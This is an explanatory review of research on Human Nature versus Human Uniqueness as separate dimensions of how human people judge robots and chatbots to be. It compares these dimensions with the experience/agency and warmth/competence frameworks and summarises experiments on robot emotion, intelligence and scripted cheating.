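# Human Nature and Human Uniqueness as separate dimensions of perceived humanness in AI agents

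## What do Human Nature and Human Uniqueness mean?

Perceived humanness is how human an observer judges something to be, regardless of what it is really like. Psychologists first studied how people make this judgement about one another. Researchers later applied the idea to robots, animated characters and chatbots, since users find some of these agents more human than others. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* (Phillips and de Visser, 2026) distinguishes two related terms. Anthropomorphism is an observer's attribution of human characteristics to something that is not human, and humanlikeness is the human features that designers deliberately give a machine. People may attribute nothing human to a robot with eyes and a face, yet they readily attribute intentions and personalities to computers without a face. Neither term implies that the machine feels or reasons.

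Złotowski, Strasser and Bartneck observed in *Dimensions of Anthropomorphism* (2014) that most research on robots placed humanness on a single scale from machine to human. An alternative comes from social psychology, where Nick Haslam proposed that people have two ideas of what makes someone human. Human Uniqueness traits are those people think separate humans from other animals, such as rationality, civility, refinement and self-control. Human Nature traits are those people think are basic to being human, such as warmth, emotion, curiosity and depth.

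The name "Human Uniqueness" is misleading in discussions of AI because it refers to traits that distinguish humans from other animals. These include rationality and self-control, which do little to distinguish people from machines, since a chess program is rational and never loses its temper. Human Nature traits, such as warmth and emotion, are the ones that separate humans from machines.

### Haslam's model

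The distinction grew out of research on dehumanization, the denial of full humanness to people. In *Dehumanization* (2006), Haslam found that writers used the word for very different things. Historians used it for propaganda that likened victims of genocide to vermin. Critics of modern medicine used it for hospitals that treat patients as passive bodies, and others used it for standardized tests, computers in the classroom, and sport. Few of these writers had explained what they meant by humanness.

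Jacques-Philippe Leyens and colleagues had shown that people credit their own group more readily than outsiders with emotions such as nostalgia, embarrassment and admiration, but credit both equally with happiness, fear and anger, which other animals share. Leyens's team therefore treated humanness as what distinguishes us from animals. Haslam thought this definition was reasonable but incomplete. We can describe a thing by comparing it with its nearest relatives, but we can also list its typical features, and the two descriptions need not match. Wings, for example, are a core feature of birds but don't reliably distinguish them from other animals. Similarly, curiosity might be fundamental to humans without being unique to them.

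If there are two senses of humanness, there should be two ways of denying it. People who deny someone Human Uniqueness see that person as coarse, uncultured, childlike and unable to control their appetites, in effect as an animal. Haslam calls this animalistic dehumanization. It tends to come with disgust or contempt, and with a sense that the other person is lower on some scale of development. People who deny someone Human Nature see that person as cold, rigid, passive and interchangeable with others, much like an object or an automaton. This is mechanistic dehumanization. It comes with indifference, and the other person seems distant or alien more than inferior.

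Haslam also expected observers to explain the behaviour of people they see as animal-like by wants and urges, and the behaviour of people they see as machine-like by causes alone, as they would a thermostat's.

The two forms of dehumanization can occur together. Haslam's example is violent pornography, which can both degrade women and turn them into objects. Neither form requires hatred or an explicit insult. Haslam meant the model to cover mild, everyday judgements, and later researchers took it that way. *A Process Account of Dehumanization* describes dehumanization as a matter of degree, in which a person keeps some human characteristics but has fewer of them than others do, or fewer than in another setting. This makes the model usable for robots, because one robot can seem to have somewhat more warmth than another without anyone deciding whether either is human.

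Human Uniqueness is defined by comparison with animals, whereas Human Nature is defined only by what is typical of or essential to people. Human Nature is linked to machines because people also think automata lack the features they consider essential to humans. This is an empirical claim about how people imagine machines, so research has to establish it separately.

Definitions of Human Uniqueness vary in the robot literature. Phillips and de Visser define it in their table of terms as what distinguishes humans from "animals or automata", whereas in Haslam's model it distinguishes humans only from animals.

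### The traits and their opposites

*Improving Humanness of Virtual Agents and Users' Cooperation through Emotions* (Ghafurian, Budnarain and Hoey, 2019) applies Haslam's scheme to an animated character. It lists five traits of Human Nature and five of Human Uniqueness, each with its opposite.

| Human Uniqueness | Opposite (animal-like) | Human Nature | Opposite (machine-like) |
|---|---|---|---|
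| Civility | Lack of culture | Emotionality | Inertness |
| Refinement | Coarseness | Warmth | Coldness |
| Moral sensibility | Amorality | Openness | Rigidity |
| Rationality | Irrationality | Agency (individuality) | Passivity |
| Maturity | Childlikeness | Depth | Superficiality |

Openness here means curiosity and flexibility of mind, not cleverness, which falls under Human Uniqueness. Agency means having a will of one's own. Researchers who study how people perceive minds use the same word for the capacity to plan and control oneself, which is much closer to Human Uniqueness. They call the capacity to feel "experience". The broad capacity for emotion belongs to Human Nature, but the refined emotions that Leyens studied, such as embarrassment, count as uniquely human.

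Haslam connects Human Uniqueness to the Enlightenment view that reason and cultivation raise people above other animals, and Human Nature to the Romantic view that passion, imagination and will come from deep within a person.

The lists describe two separate dimensions, not opposite ends of one scale. In-Mind's *Human, or Less than Human?*, a magazine article in which members of Haslam's group describe their own research, gives one trait for each combination. People may see imagination as both unique to humans and part of human nature, politeness as unique to humans but not part of human nature, curiosity as part of human nature but shared with animals, and timidity as neither unique to humans nor part of human nature.

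Ghafurian and colleagues argue that humans and machines are on the same side of the Human Uniqueness divide, so a developer who builds a machine has already partly solved the problem of making it seem human on that dimension. They argue that machines differ most from people in Human Nature. The claim about Human Uniqueness is convincing for rationality but less obvious for moral sensibility or maturity. A pocket calculator is neither mature nor childish, and how people perceive a particular machine on those traits has to be measured.

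### Evidence from judgements of people

The two senses first appeared in ratings of adjectives. In *More human than you* (2005), Haslam, Paul Bain and three colleagues asked participants to rate personality traits on two statements: that the trait is exclusively or uniquely human and does not apply to other species, and that it is an aspect of human nature. In three studies, the two ratings were either uncorrelated or negatively correlated across traits, which suggests that people do not have a single idea of humanness. The researchers had started with few preconceptions, and In-Mind's article reports that the result surprised them.

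Participants rated both good and bad traits as uniquely human, including "idealistic", "analytical", "conservative", "talkative" and "absentminded". The traits they attributed to human nature included "ambitious", "curious", "emotional", "passionate" and "sociable". Temperament traits, such as anxiety or liveliness, scored low on uniqueness, which makes sense because horses can be nervous and dogs can be excitable too.

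The researchers then asked participants what they believed about each kind of trait. Participants thought Human Nature traits were common in the population, found in every culture, tied to emotion and present from early in life. They thought Human Uniqueness traits were less common, less universal, unrelated to emotion and late to develop. They saw only Human Nature traits as deep-rooted, as something inside the person that causes consistent behaviour. In an earlier study by Haslam's group, participants had similarly described these traits as biologically based and hard to change. So people seem to believe in a shared inborn core, to which upbringing adds manners and reason.

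A zero correlation across adjectives shows that the two questions pick out different words, but not that the two scores will diverge when people judge a particular individual. The 2005 studies offer evidence on this second point. Undergraduates attributed more Human Nature traits to themselves than to the average student. Thinking well of themselves doesn't fully explain this, because in several of the group's studies the tendency was even stronger for undesirable traits, such as jealousy. The researchers found no such gap for Human Uniqueness traits. In effect, students saw the average student as slightly more robotic than themselves but no more like an animal.

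In *Animals and androids*, Loughnan and Haslam (2007) tested directly for links between social groups and animals or machines. They used the go/no-go association task, which leaves participants little time to reflect. Words flashed on a screen for less than a second, and undergraduates decided whether each word belonged to either of two categories, such as "artist" and "animal", or to neither. Sorting should be easier when participants already associate the two categories. The researchers chose artists because they are stereotyped as imaginative and spirited but lacking restraint, and businesspeople because they are stereotyped as rational and self-controlled but unfeeling. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Do I Hate Thee?*, the words included "easel" and "surrealism" for artists, "briefcase" and "boardroom" for businesspeople, "platypus" and "kangaroo" for animals,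 and "software" for machines.

Participants associated artists with animals and Human Nature traits, and businesspeople with automata and Human Uniqueness traits. They also associated Human Uniqueness traits more with automata than with animals, and Human Nature traits more with animals than with automata. This is good evidence that Human Uniqueness does not separate people from machines. When making quick associations, participants readily linked words for refinement and rationality with words for computers.

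The experiment supports a more modest conclusion about artists and businesspeople. Loughnan and Haslam cautioned, in a statement quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *Animals and Androids*, that the findings do not show people directly likening certain groups to nonhumans. An association between "boardroom" and "software" could also arise partly because offices are full of computers. That objection is weaker against the result for traits.

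Haslam had raised a different worry in 2006. The Romantic picture of humanity is a Western inheritance, and Human Nature might be less distinct from Human Uniqueness where people do not share that picture. *Subhuman, Inhuman, and Superhuman* (Haslam, Caterina Suitner and three colleagues, 2008) addressed this by comparing which mental capacities people in Australia, China and Italy believe differentiate humans from animals, robots and supernatural beings. The patterns were consistent across the three countries, and humans differed from nonhumans on two dimensions that closely resembled Human Nature and Human Uniqueness. Compared with humans, participants saw animals as lacking higher cognitive powers and refined emotion but having sharper perception. They saw robots as mainly lacking emotion and desire, and supernatural beings as better than humans at both thinking and perceiving.

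The result for robots bears directly on AI agents because participants judged robots themselves, rather than businesspeople as a stand-in. It also suggests that the machine contrast is not limited to Australian students. But the study concerned mental capacities, like wanting or reasoning, rather than personality traits, like warm or polite, so it supports the broad division more than any particular list of words.

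*Dehumanization as a Response to Uncivil and Immoral Behaviors* points to a general lack of studies showing that people associate the characteristics on the Human Uniqueness list, such as civility, with that sense of humanness. This criticism seems partly fair. The 2005 participants did rate individual adjectives for uniqueness, but headings such as "civility" and "moral sensibility" are the psychologists' summary of those adjectives. A questionnaire that asks about the headings therefore relies on that summary rather than on the adjectives participants rated.

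### Two questionnaires for agents

When researchers turned to robots and animated characters they needed to convert all this into scores, and they did it in two ways.

Złotowski and colleagues used a list of 20 traits, ten for each dimension. After a quiz game with NAO, a small humanoid robot, participants rated how well each trait described it, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much). Half the traits for each dimension are undesirable, because if every trait were desirable, a robot that people merely liked would be rated as human. In research on how people judge each other, confusing "bad" with "less than human" is still a problem. *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions* addresses this problem, and its title states its central finding.

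Here is the full list, with ratings from one participant for one robot. **The traits are real and the ratings are invented.**

| Human Uniqueness trait | Invented rating | Human Nature trait | Invented rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadminded | 3 | Curious | 2 |
| Humble | 4 | Friendly | 4 |
| Organized | 6 | Fun-loving | 2 |
| Polite | 6 | Sociable | 3 |
| Thorough | 6 | Trusting | 3 |
| Cold | 5 | Aggressive | 1 |
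| Conservative | 4 | Distractible | 1 |
| Hard-hearted | 3 | Impatient | 1 |
| Rude | 1 | Jealous | 1 |
| Shallow | 4 | Nervous | 2 |

The Human Uniqueness ratings add up to 42, an average of 4.2, and the Human Nature ratings add up to 20, an average of 2.0. This participant sees a well-mannered, methodical machine with little inner life. A single humanness score would be 3.1, the same as for a robot with the two averages reversed, such as a moody, affectionate one with no manners.

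"Cold", "shallow" and "rude" raise the Human Uniqueness score, even though the earlier table uses coldness and superficiality to describe a lack of Human Nature, and rudeness is the opposite of civility. They count because the list is based on whether a trait applies to other species. Presumably a lizard cannot be hard-hearted, or a goat rude, in the sense that a person can. An undesirable trait can therefore be as uniquely human as a desirable one.

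Ghafurian and colleagues used an 18-question questionnaire, which participants answered by moving a continuous slider. Two questions measured the dimensions directly, one contrasting human-like with animal-like and the other contrasting human-like with machine-like. The other 16 covered individual traits, which the researchers took from *Attributing and denying humanness to others* (Haslam, Loughnan and colleagues, 2008). They define each trait by contrast with its opposite, such as warmth with coldness and rationality with irrationality.

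The format of the questionnaire can change the result. Suppose, continuing the invented case, that a designer gives the robot a kinder voice, and the participant now rates it 6 instead of 4 for "friendly" and 2 instead of 5 for "cold". On the 20-trait list, Human Nature rises from 2.0 to 2.2, but Human Uniqueness falls from 4.2 to 3.9 because "cold" counts towards it. Now suppose the participant had instead rated the robot on the ten pairs of opposites, each from 1 to 7, and had moved it from 3 to 6 between cold and warm. With five pairs to a dimension, Human Nature rises by 0.6 and Human Uniqueness does not change. The same kinder voice lowers Human Uniqueness in one format and leaves it unchanged in the other, which is reason to doubt that the two formats measure quite the same thing.

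## Are these the same as experience and agency, or warmth and competence?

Many studies of robots and chatbots don't use the Human Nature and Human Uniqueness questionnaires. In some, people rate how much an agent can feel (experience) and how well it can plan and control itself (agency). In others, they rate how warm and how competent it seems. Writers often treat the three pairs as the same two dimensions, so that any finding about a chatbot's warmth would also be a finding about its Human Nature. The pairs overlap a good deal, but several traits that fall under one dimension in one pair fall under the opposite dimension in another.

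### The mind survey

Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, asked whether people judge minds on a single scale, from less mind to more. Visitors to a website compared 13 characters: a frog, a family dog, a chimpanzee, a seven-week-old fetus, a baby, a five-year-old girl, a woman, a man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a dead woman, God, themselves, and a robot named Kismet. Each survey asked one question about all 78 pairs of characters, such as which of the two is more capable of feeling pain, and visitors answered on a five-point scale. Eighteen questions concerned mental capacities and six concerned personal judgements, such as which character the visitor liked more. The researchers analysed 2,399 completed surveys from 2,040 people.

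They averaged the answers to give every character a score on every capacity. They then used factor analysis, which replaces many correlated measures with a few underlying ones, to see which capacities rose and fell together across characters. Two factors, experience and agency, accounted for nearly all the variation. Experience covered hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy. Agency covered self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought.

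The paper reports that Experience explains 88% of the variance and Agency 8%, but these figures describe the factors before rotation, a step that turns the two axes until each capacity lies as close as possible to one of them. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception*, list the loadings after rotation, meaning how strongly each capacity correlates with each factor. The sum of the squared loadings shows that each factor explains just under half of the variance. The 88% reflects a general tendency for characters with more of one capacity to have more of all of them.

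Visitors read that the robot Kismet picks up social signals from sight and sound and responds with its gaze, face, posture and babbling. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, report that it scored between the chimpanzee and the five-year-old on Agency, and about level with the dead woman on Experience. Its moderate Agency score depends partly on the other characters, who included a fetus and a frog, because the scores were relative.

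Ladak and colleagues had 975 Americans rate 14 AI systems and 12 other entities directly, on scales from 0 to 100. Every AI system scored above inanimate objects on agency, and the highest, Meta's Cicero, which plays the board game Diplomacy, scored about the same as a chicken. Participants rated ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock. So the gap between agency and experience remained 18 years later, although these systems ranked lower on agency than Kismet had.

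The two factors also correlated with different moral judgements. When visitors chose which character deserved more punishment for causing a death, their answers correlated at 0.82 with Agency and 0.22 with Experience. When they chose which character it would be more painful to harm, the correlations were 0.26 with Agency and 0.85 with Experience. These figures are rough because there were only 13 characters, but the differences between the two factors are large.

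### The usual alignment

Warmth and competence come from research on how people judge one another. In *Universal dimensions of social cognition*, Fiske, Cuddy and Glick argue that when social animals meet, each must determine immediately whether the other intends good or harm, and then whether the other can act on that intention. Warmth is the judgement of intent, and competence is the judgement of ability.

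Li, Leidner and Castano (2014), in *Toward a Comprehensive Taxonomy of Dehumanization*, merge the three pairs into two dimensions. One combines Human Nature with experience and warmth, and the other combines Human Uniqueness with agency and competence. This is a natural reading because both Haslam's group and the mind survey found that people deny robots feeling, and that reason and self-control set humans apart from animals.

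Haslam's group, in its In-Mind article, calls the mind survey's dimensions of experience and agency "very similar" to its own. But it says that Human Nature and Human Uniqueness are "not reducible" to warmth and competence, despite some overlap in meaning. One reason is that warmth and competence consist mostly of desirable traits, whereas each of Haslam's dimensions includes undesirable ones.

### Traits that change sides

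The most confusing term is "agency", which has different meanings in Haslam's work and the mind survey. For Haslam it means a will of one's own, which belongs to Human Nature, while self-control belongs to Human Uniqueness. In the mind survey, self-control has the highest loading on Agency (0.97), and planning also belongs to that dimension. A warehouse robot that works out an efficient route and never departs from its instructions therefore has agency in the mind-survey sense but almost none in Haslam's. A toddler who refuses to put on her shoes has agency in Haslam's sense but little in the mind-survey sense.

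Of the 18 capacities, "personality", which the survey defined as having traits that make a character unique, is the closest to Haslam's individual agency. It loaded on Experience at 0.72 and on Agency at 0.68, so the researchers listed it under Experience by only a small margin. Swapping the labels would not make the two schemes match exactly.

Emotions divide differently too. Leyens's team treated embarrassment as uniquely human, but in the survey it fell under Experience, again narrowly (a loading of 0.70, against 0.65 for Agency). Recognizing how others feel fell under Agency (0.83). A chatbot that correctly notices a user is upset might then seem to have more agency, even though the user would probably describe it as warm. The survey had no questions about friendliness or curiosity, which are central to Human Nature. Its purest measure of Experience was hunger, which is not on Haslam's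 list.

Human Uniqueness and Agency both include a moral sense, since Haslam counts moral sensibility as Human Uniqueness and, in the survey, the capacity to tell right from wrong loaded on Agency at 0.93. The psychologists Shalom Schwartz and Naomi Struch had argued that denying people prosocial values, such as helpfulness and forgiveness, means denying what is uniquely human. Haslam answered that people judge prosocial characteristics to be part of Human Nature. His scheme therefore puts moral sensibility and kindness on different dimensions, while warmth combines them, because the traits researchers use to measure it include "honest" and "well-intentioned" as well as "friendly".

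Competence covers only part of Human Uniqueness. Researchers usually measure it with the traits "competent", "intelligent", "skillful" and "capable", which leave out refinement and civility. People would describe a pocket calculator as highly capable at arithmetic, but not as refined or civil.

Crawford, Modri and Motyl (2013), in *Bleeding-Heart Liberals and Hard-Hearted Conservatives*, tested whether Human Nature and Human Uniqueness give the same results as warmth and competence. They asked 119 Americans to rate liberals and conservatives on all four dimensions, from 1 to 6. Liberals scored higher on both Human Nature (3.89 against 3.57) and warmth (4.12 against 3.59). Conservatives scored higher on Human Uniqueness (3.76 against 3.42), but the difference in competence (4.19 against 4.06) was not statistically significant. The researchers concluded that the humanness traits measure something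 that warmth and competence do not.

Conservatives' higher Human Uniqueness score came entirely from undesirable traits that are close to the opposite of warmth: "cold", "shallow", "stingy", "hard-hearted" and "impersonal". Averaged over liberal, moderate and conservative participants, conservatives scored 3.82 on these traits and liberals 2.97. On desirable Human Uniqueness traits, such as "polite" and "organized", conservatives scored slightly lower than liberals (3.70 against 3.87). The study is good evidence that scores on Human Uniqueness and competence can differ, but weak evidence that refinement or civility was the reason.

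### Do low scores produce the expected animals and machines?

If agency were the same as Human Uniqueness, and experience the same as Human Nature, people who seem to lack agency should also seem like animals, and people who seem to lack experience should seem like machines. Morera, Quiles and colleagues (2018) tested this in Spain in *Perception of mind and dehumanization*. First, 485 people rated pictured targets on six mental capacities, from 0 to 6. A homeless person and a drug addict averaged 1.56 on agency and 3.66 on experience. A terrorist, a mercenary and the Devil averaged 2.92 on agency and 1.50 on experience. Four people in professional jobs and the participants themselves averaged above 4 on both.

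Then 76 students rated how well human, animal and machine words fitted pairs of these people. The homeless person and the drug addict had the lowest agency, yet human words (4.27) fitted them far better than animal words (2.46). Machine words did fit the terrorist and the mercenary (4.12), but animal words (3.11) also fitted them better than any other pair. The researchers suggest that Spain's economic crisis made participants more inclined to see homeless people as victims like themselves. That may be so, but the terrorist's result counts against a neat alignment between the dimensions, since it shows that people can associate someone who seems unfeeling with animals as well as machines.

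Translation can also affect which dimension a trait falls under. Consciousness fell under experience in the American survey but under agency in the Spanish one, perhaps because the Spanish word *consciencia* suggests thinking more than feeling.

### Which traits predict humanness?

Comparisons like these can be circular, because researchers often measure Human Nature with words such as "friendly" and "active" and then find that friendliness predicts it. Formanowicz, Bettinsoli and colleagues (2023), in *The role of agency and communion in humanness conceptualization*, avoided this by asking about humanness directly. In their first study, 177 people rated 40 personality traits from Haslam's 2005 research on five questions, each from 1 to 7. Three questions asked how valuable the trait is for agency, sociability and morality. The other two, based on Haslam's research, asked about Human Nature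 and Human Uniqueness.

Here "agency" has another meaning, close to competence. It refers to being efficient and striving to achieve goals. Sociability means friendliness and care for warm relations, and morality means distinguishing right from wrong. Researchers often combine sociability and morality as "communion", which corresponds roughly to warmth.

Agency predicted both kinds of humanness. Sociability predicted only Human Nature, and morality predicted only Human Uniqueness. A model that gave agency and sociability equal weight for Human Nature, and agency and morality equal weight for Human Uniqueness, fitted the data about as well as one that let the weights differ. So neither dimension had a single strongest predictor.

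Both halves of the usual alignment hold only partly in these results. Competence-like traits did not belong to Human Uniqueness alone, and warmth split between the dimensions, with friendliness under Human Nature and morality under Human Uniqueness. Haslam's model predicts the split in warmth but does less well with agency, which it places only under Human Nature. However, by agency Haslam meant a person's own will, not efficiency.

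A trait's agency, sociability and morality were also weak predictors of its humanness ratings, together explaining 8% of the variation in Human Nature and 3% in Human Uniqueness. In an earlier study by Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues, which measured humanness with the usual trait lists, the figure was between 44% and 58%. That study also differed in having participants rate national groups, but overlapping words in the measures probably account for much of the contrast.

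The results differed in the second study, where 189 people rated how human each trait was on a single scale. Agency, sociability and morality predicted the ratings about equally and together explained 40% of the variation. Formanowicz and colleagues suggest that people hear "human" in general as a compliment, so any desirable trait counts towards it. If that also holds for AI agents, warmth and competence may affect a chatbot's rating on "how human does it seem?" more than its ratings on Haslam's two questions. But participants in both studies rated words, not machines, so the percentages can't be assumed to apply to chatbots.

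Studies that use different labels are easiest to compare trait by trait. In the table, the experience and agency column follows the 2007 survey, and the warmth and competence column follows the eight traits that Crawford and colleagues used.

| Trait | Haslam's pair | Experience and agency | Warmth and competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion, such as joy | Human Nature | Experience | Neither |
| Friendliness | Human Nature | Not asked | Warmth |
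| A will of one's own | Human Nature | Not asked directly | Neither |
| Embarrassment | Human Uniqueness | Experience, narrowly | Neither |
| Self-control | Human Uniqueness | Agency | Neither |
| Sense of right and wrong | Human Uniqueness | Agency | Warmth, through honesty |
| Reasoning | Human Uniqueness | Agency, narrowly | Competence |
| Civility and refinement | Human Uniqueness | Not asked | Neither |

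## What happens when an agent's emotion and its intelligence are varied separately?

Researchers can test whether people judge a single machine on two separate dimensions by changing one feature of the machine at a time. If the dimensions are separate, showing emotion should raise a robot's score only on Human Nature, and greater intelligence should raise its score only on Human Uniqueness. Złotowski and colleagues tested both predictions in their 2014 experiment, which used the 20-trait questionnaire.

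### A quiz with a robot

Each participant hosted a quiz modelled on the American television show *Jeopardy!*, with the humanoid robot NAO as the contestant. The clues came from the 2011 contest in which IBM's computer Watson beat human champions, and participants heard about that victory before they started. The participant read out five clues about the European Union, checked each reply against a card, and told the robot whether it was right. An operator behind a curtain controlled the robot, a setup known as "Wizard of Oz".

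The researchers varied the robot's reactions and its answers. The robot, NAO, has no facial expressions, so the emotional version used sounds and gestures. It said "Yippee" and raised its hands when the participant marked an answer right, and said "Ohh" and lowered its head and body when the participant marked it wrong. The unemotional version said "OK" in both cases and moved its hands at random, so it was about as lively as the emotional one. Some participants met a robot that always answered correctly, and others met one that gave wrong answers. These were the wrong answers Watson had ranked as most probable, so they were still sensible.

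Varying emotion and intelligence separately gave four versions of the robot, and each participant met one. The researchers recruited 40 people at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand and excluded five who were not native English speakers. None of the remaining 35 had interacted with a robot before.

The table gives the average ratings. General humanlikeness is rated on a single six-question scale, with items such as "artificial" to "natural". An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

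| Rating (scale) | Unemotional | Emotional | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity for basic emotions (1–7) | 1.62 | 2.86* | 2.38 | 2.22 |
| Perceived intelligence (1–5) | 3.59 | 3.80 | 3.13 | 4.24* |
| General humanlikeness (1–5) | 1.86 | 2.51* | 2.34 | 2.09 |
| Human Nature (1–7) | 2.08 | 2.77* | 2.47 | 2.44 |
| Human Uniqueness (1–7) | 3.11 | 2.92 | 2.82 | 3.18 |

Participants rated the emotional robot as more capable of emotion, and they rated the robot that gave right answers as more intelligent, by over a point on a five-point scale. Emotion also raised ratings of Human Nature and general humanlikeness, but right answers had no significant effect on either of these or on Human Uniqueness.

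The best evidence that emotion affects the two dimensions differently comes from subtracting each participant's Human Nature score from their Human Uniqueness score. The average gap was 1.03 for the unemotional robot and 0.15 for the emotional one, a significant difference. Part of this may come from the questionnaire, because a robot that cheers probably seems less "cold", which lowers its Human Uniqueness score.

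The design also tied the type of emotion to the answers. An emotional robot that was always right only cheered, and one that was wrong only showed disappointment. The researchers found no sign that the effect of emotion depended on the answers, but with about nine people per version they could have detected only a very large difference.

A later experiment, reported in *Understanding Anthropomorphism in the Interaction Between Users and Robots* (Złotowski, 2015), avoids this problem. It used a similar quiz in Japan with Robovie R2, a machine-like robot with a head and arms. This time the robot always gave three right answers and two wrong ones, so the emotional version showed both joy and disappointment. The 40 students gave the emotional robot a higher Human Nature score (3.70 against 3.11). They also rated its performance higher, at 72.6 out of 100 against 63.9, although both versions gave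 the same answers. General humanlikeness did not differ significantly. The experiment confirms the effect of emotion on Human Nature, but it can't show whether Human Uniqueness stayed the same because Złotowski did not measure it.

How often a robot displays emotion matters too. *EmoACT* (2025) compared a basic robot with two emotional versions, one of which displayed emotion more often. The more expressive robot scored significantly higher than the basic one on pain, pleasure and joy, three of the four questions about experience. The less expressive robot scored lower than the basic one. Perceived intelligence did not differ significantly between the emotional and basic versions, which matches the 2014 result.

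### Why did right answers make so little difference?

Złotowski and colleagues had expected intelligence to raise Human Uniqueness, and they considered several reasons why it didn't. One was that many participants probably did not know the answers themselves, so a contestant who always got them right might have seemed less like a person. The robot with the right answers was rated slightly lower on general humanlikeness, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

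The researchers thought it more plausible that even the robot that gave wrong answers was impressive, because it seemed to understand spoken clues and made reasonable guesses. Participants were therefore judging either a capable machine or a slightly more capable one. The ratings fit this explanation, since this robot still scored above the midpoint of the intelligence scale. A robot that answered with nonsense would have been a better comparison.

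In an earlier experiment, a robot's intelligence affected how often people hit it. Bartneck, Verbunt and colleagues (2007), in *To kill a mockingbird robot*, gave 25 students a small crawling robot that follows light. In the "smart" version, both light sensors were fully sensitive. In the "stupid" version, one sensor was turned down so far that the robot wandered about. After three minutes of play, the experimenter handed the student a hammer and said that the robot had not evolved enough intelligence and had to be killed. One student remarked, "I didn't like to kill the poor boy." Students hit the smart robot 3.4 times on average and the stupid one 9.6 times.

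The two results are compatible. As Złotowski and colleagues point out, reluctance to smash something shows that it seems alive, which is different from seeming human. People may hesitate to crush a beetle without thinking it resembles a person. The 2007 experiment was also small, and a camera fault prevented the researchers from measuring how long students hesitated.

The questionnaire may be another reason. The ten Human Uniqueness traits on the 20-trait list do not include "rational", "intelligent" or "knowledgeable", and a correct answer about the European Union is little evidence of whether a robot is "humble" or "polite". Only "thorough" and perhaps "organized" seem relevant. Participants may therefore have thought the robot was highly intelligent without changing their Human Uniqueness ratings.

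The sample was also too small to show that intelligence has no effect. Right answers raised the average Human Uniqueness score by 0.36, while emotion raised Human Nature by 0.69. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of right answers runs from about −0.25 to 0.97, so intelligence may have no effect on Human Uniqueness or one as large as emotion had on Human Nature. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.36 would take roughly 200 people. The effect of emotion is also uncertain, with an interval from about 0.1 to 1.3, but the Japanese replication makes it more credible.

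### Testing intention and friendliness instead

The 2014 paper suggested that intentionality, the capacity to act on purpose, might influence Human Uniqueness more than intelligence does. Złotowski tested this with 52 Japanese students who played ten rounds of *acchi muite hoi* with a robot. In this game, one player points while the other turns their head. The student pointed, and the robot lost the round if it turned its head the same way. The experimenter said the robot would be destroyed unless it won at least eight rounds. In one version, the robot played fairly and admitted that it had not won enough. In the other, it cheated in three rounds by waiting to see where the student pointed, then falsely claimed to have won.

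Of the 26 students who met the cheating robot, 20 said afterwards that it had tried to cheat, and four thought it had a technical fault. But the cheating robot scored lower on the desirable Human Uniqueness traits than the fair one (3.74 against 4.44), though the difference just missed statistical significance. Złotowski noted that showing intentions through positive actions might have had a different effect. Civility and moral sensibility are part of Human Uniqueness, so the robot's cheating and lying may have cancelled out whatever it gained by seeming to have a purpose.

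In another experiment, 58 students had job interviews with a robot. A friendly robot nodded and made approving sounds, while an unfriendly one shook its head or made a sound that conveys rude indifference in Japanese. The friendly robot scored higher on Human Nature (3.21 against 2.67), but Human Uniqueness did not change significantly. However, the Human Uniqueness questions had a reliability of only 0.54. Reliability measures how consistently the questions agree with one another, with 1 as the maximum, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. Such low reliability makes a real change in Human Uniqueness hard to detect.

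Złotowski concluded that Human Uniqueness matters less for robots, and advised engineers who want a robot to seem human to work on emotion and sociability. Three experiments support this advice. The claim about Human Uniqueness has weaker support, because it depends on a questionnaire that left out intelligence, a robot that showed intention by cheating, and an unreliable scale.

### How the two scores relate

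If Human Nature and Human Uniqueness are separate judgements, the score a person gives a robot on one should not simply follow the score they give it on the other. In the 2014 quiz by Złotowski and colleagues, participants who saw more Human Nature in NAO also tended to see more Human Uniqueness, with a correlation of 0.55. This doesn't contradict the 2005 studies by Haslam's group, because those correlated ratings across adjectives, while the quiz correlated them across people who had all rated the same robot. Some people are more willing than others to credit a robot with any trait, and this alone would produce a positive correlation.

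Ratings of NAO's general humanlikeness correlated at 0.47 with Human Nature but only 0.14 with Human Uniqueness, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.03). How human NAO seemed overall was more closely related to whether it seemed friendly or curious than to whether it seemed polite or thorough, as Haslam's model predicts for a machine.

The researchers then looked for signs that the two dimensions were independent by splitting the participants at the median score on each. Among the half who gave NAO low Human Nature scores, the dimensions correlated at 0.67, compared with 0.15 among the half who gave high scores. Splitting by Human Uniqueness gave a similar pattern, with correlations of 0.65 in the low half and 0.22 in the high half. The researchers concluded that the dimensions are related when people attribute few human traits to a robot and independent when people attribute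 more.

This conclusion is doubtful. Each half contained only 17 or 18 people, so a correlation of 0.15 could easily reflect a true value of 0.5. The difference between 0.67 and 0.15 is not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.08). Cutting a group in half also narrows the range of scores, which can weaken a correlation by itself.

Finally, the researchers ran a confirmatory factor analysis, which checks how well a grouping of questions into factors, chosen in advance, reproduces the data. They compared a model with two factors, one for each dimension, against a model with a single factor. Both fitted badly. On one common measure of error, where researchers usually accept values up to about 0.08, both scored 0.18. On another, the single-factor model did slightly better (0.16 against 0.19).

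The analysis had little chance of establishing the number of dimensions, because the two-factor model has 41 unknown quantities, including a loading for each of the 20 traits, and the researchers had to estimate them from 35 people. They said that future studies would need much larger samples. The quiz therefore shows that emotion moved the two scores differently, but it provides almost no evidence about whether two is the right number of dimensions.

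### Changing only the description

Wang and Krumhuber (2018), in *Mind Perception of Robots Varies With Their Economic Versus Social Function*, varied only what people read about a robot's purpose. Participants in the quiz saw a robot act. Participants rated "emotion" (the capacity to experience emotions, have feelings and be emotional) and "cognition" (the capacity to exercise self-control, think analytically and be rational), each from 0 to 100. The study didn't use the Human Nature and Human Uniqueness questionnaires. Its emotion rating covers part of Human Nature and its cognition rating covers part of Human Uniqueness, but neither covers civility or refinement.

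The researchers expected people to infer a robot's mind from its job, as they do with businesspeople and artists. Earlier research had found that people see companies as colder than charities.

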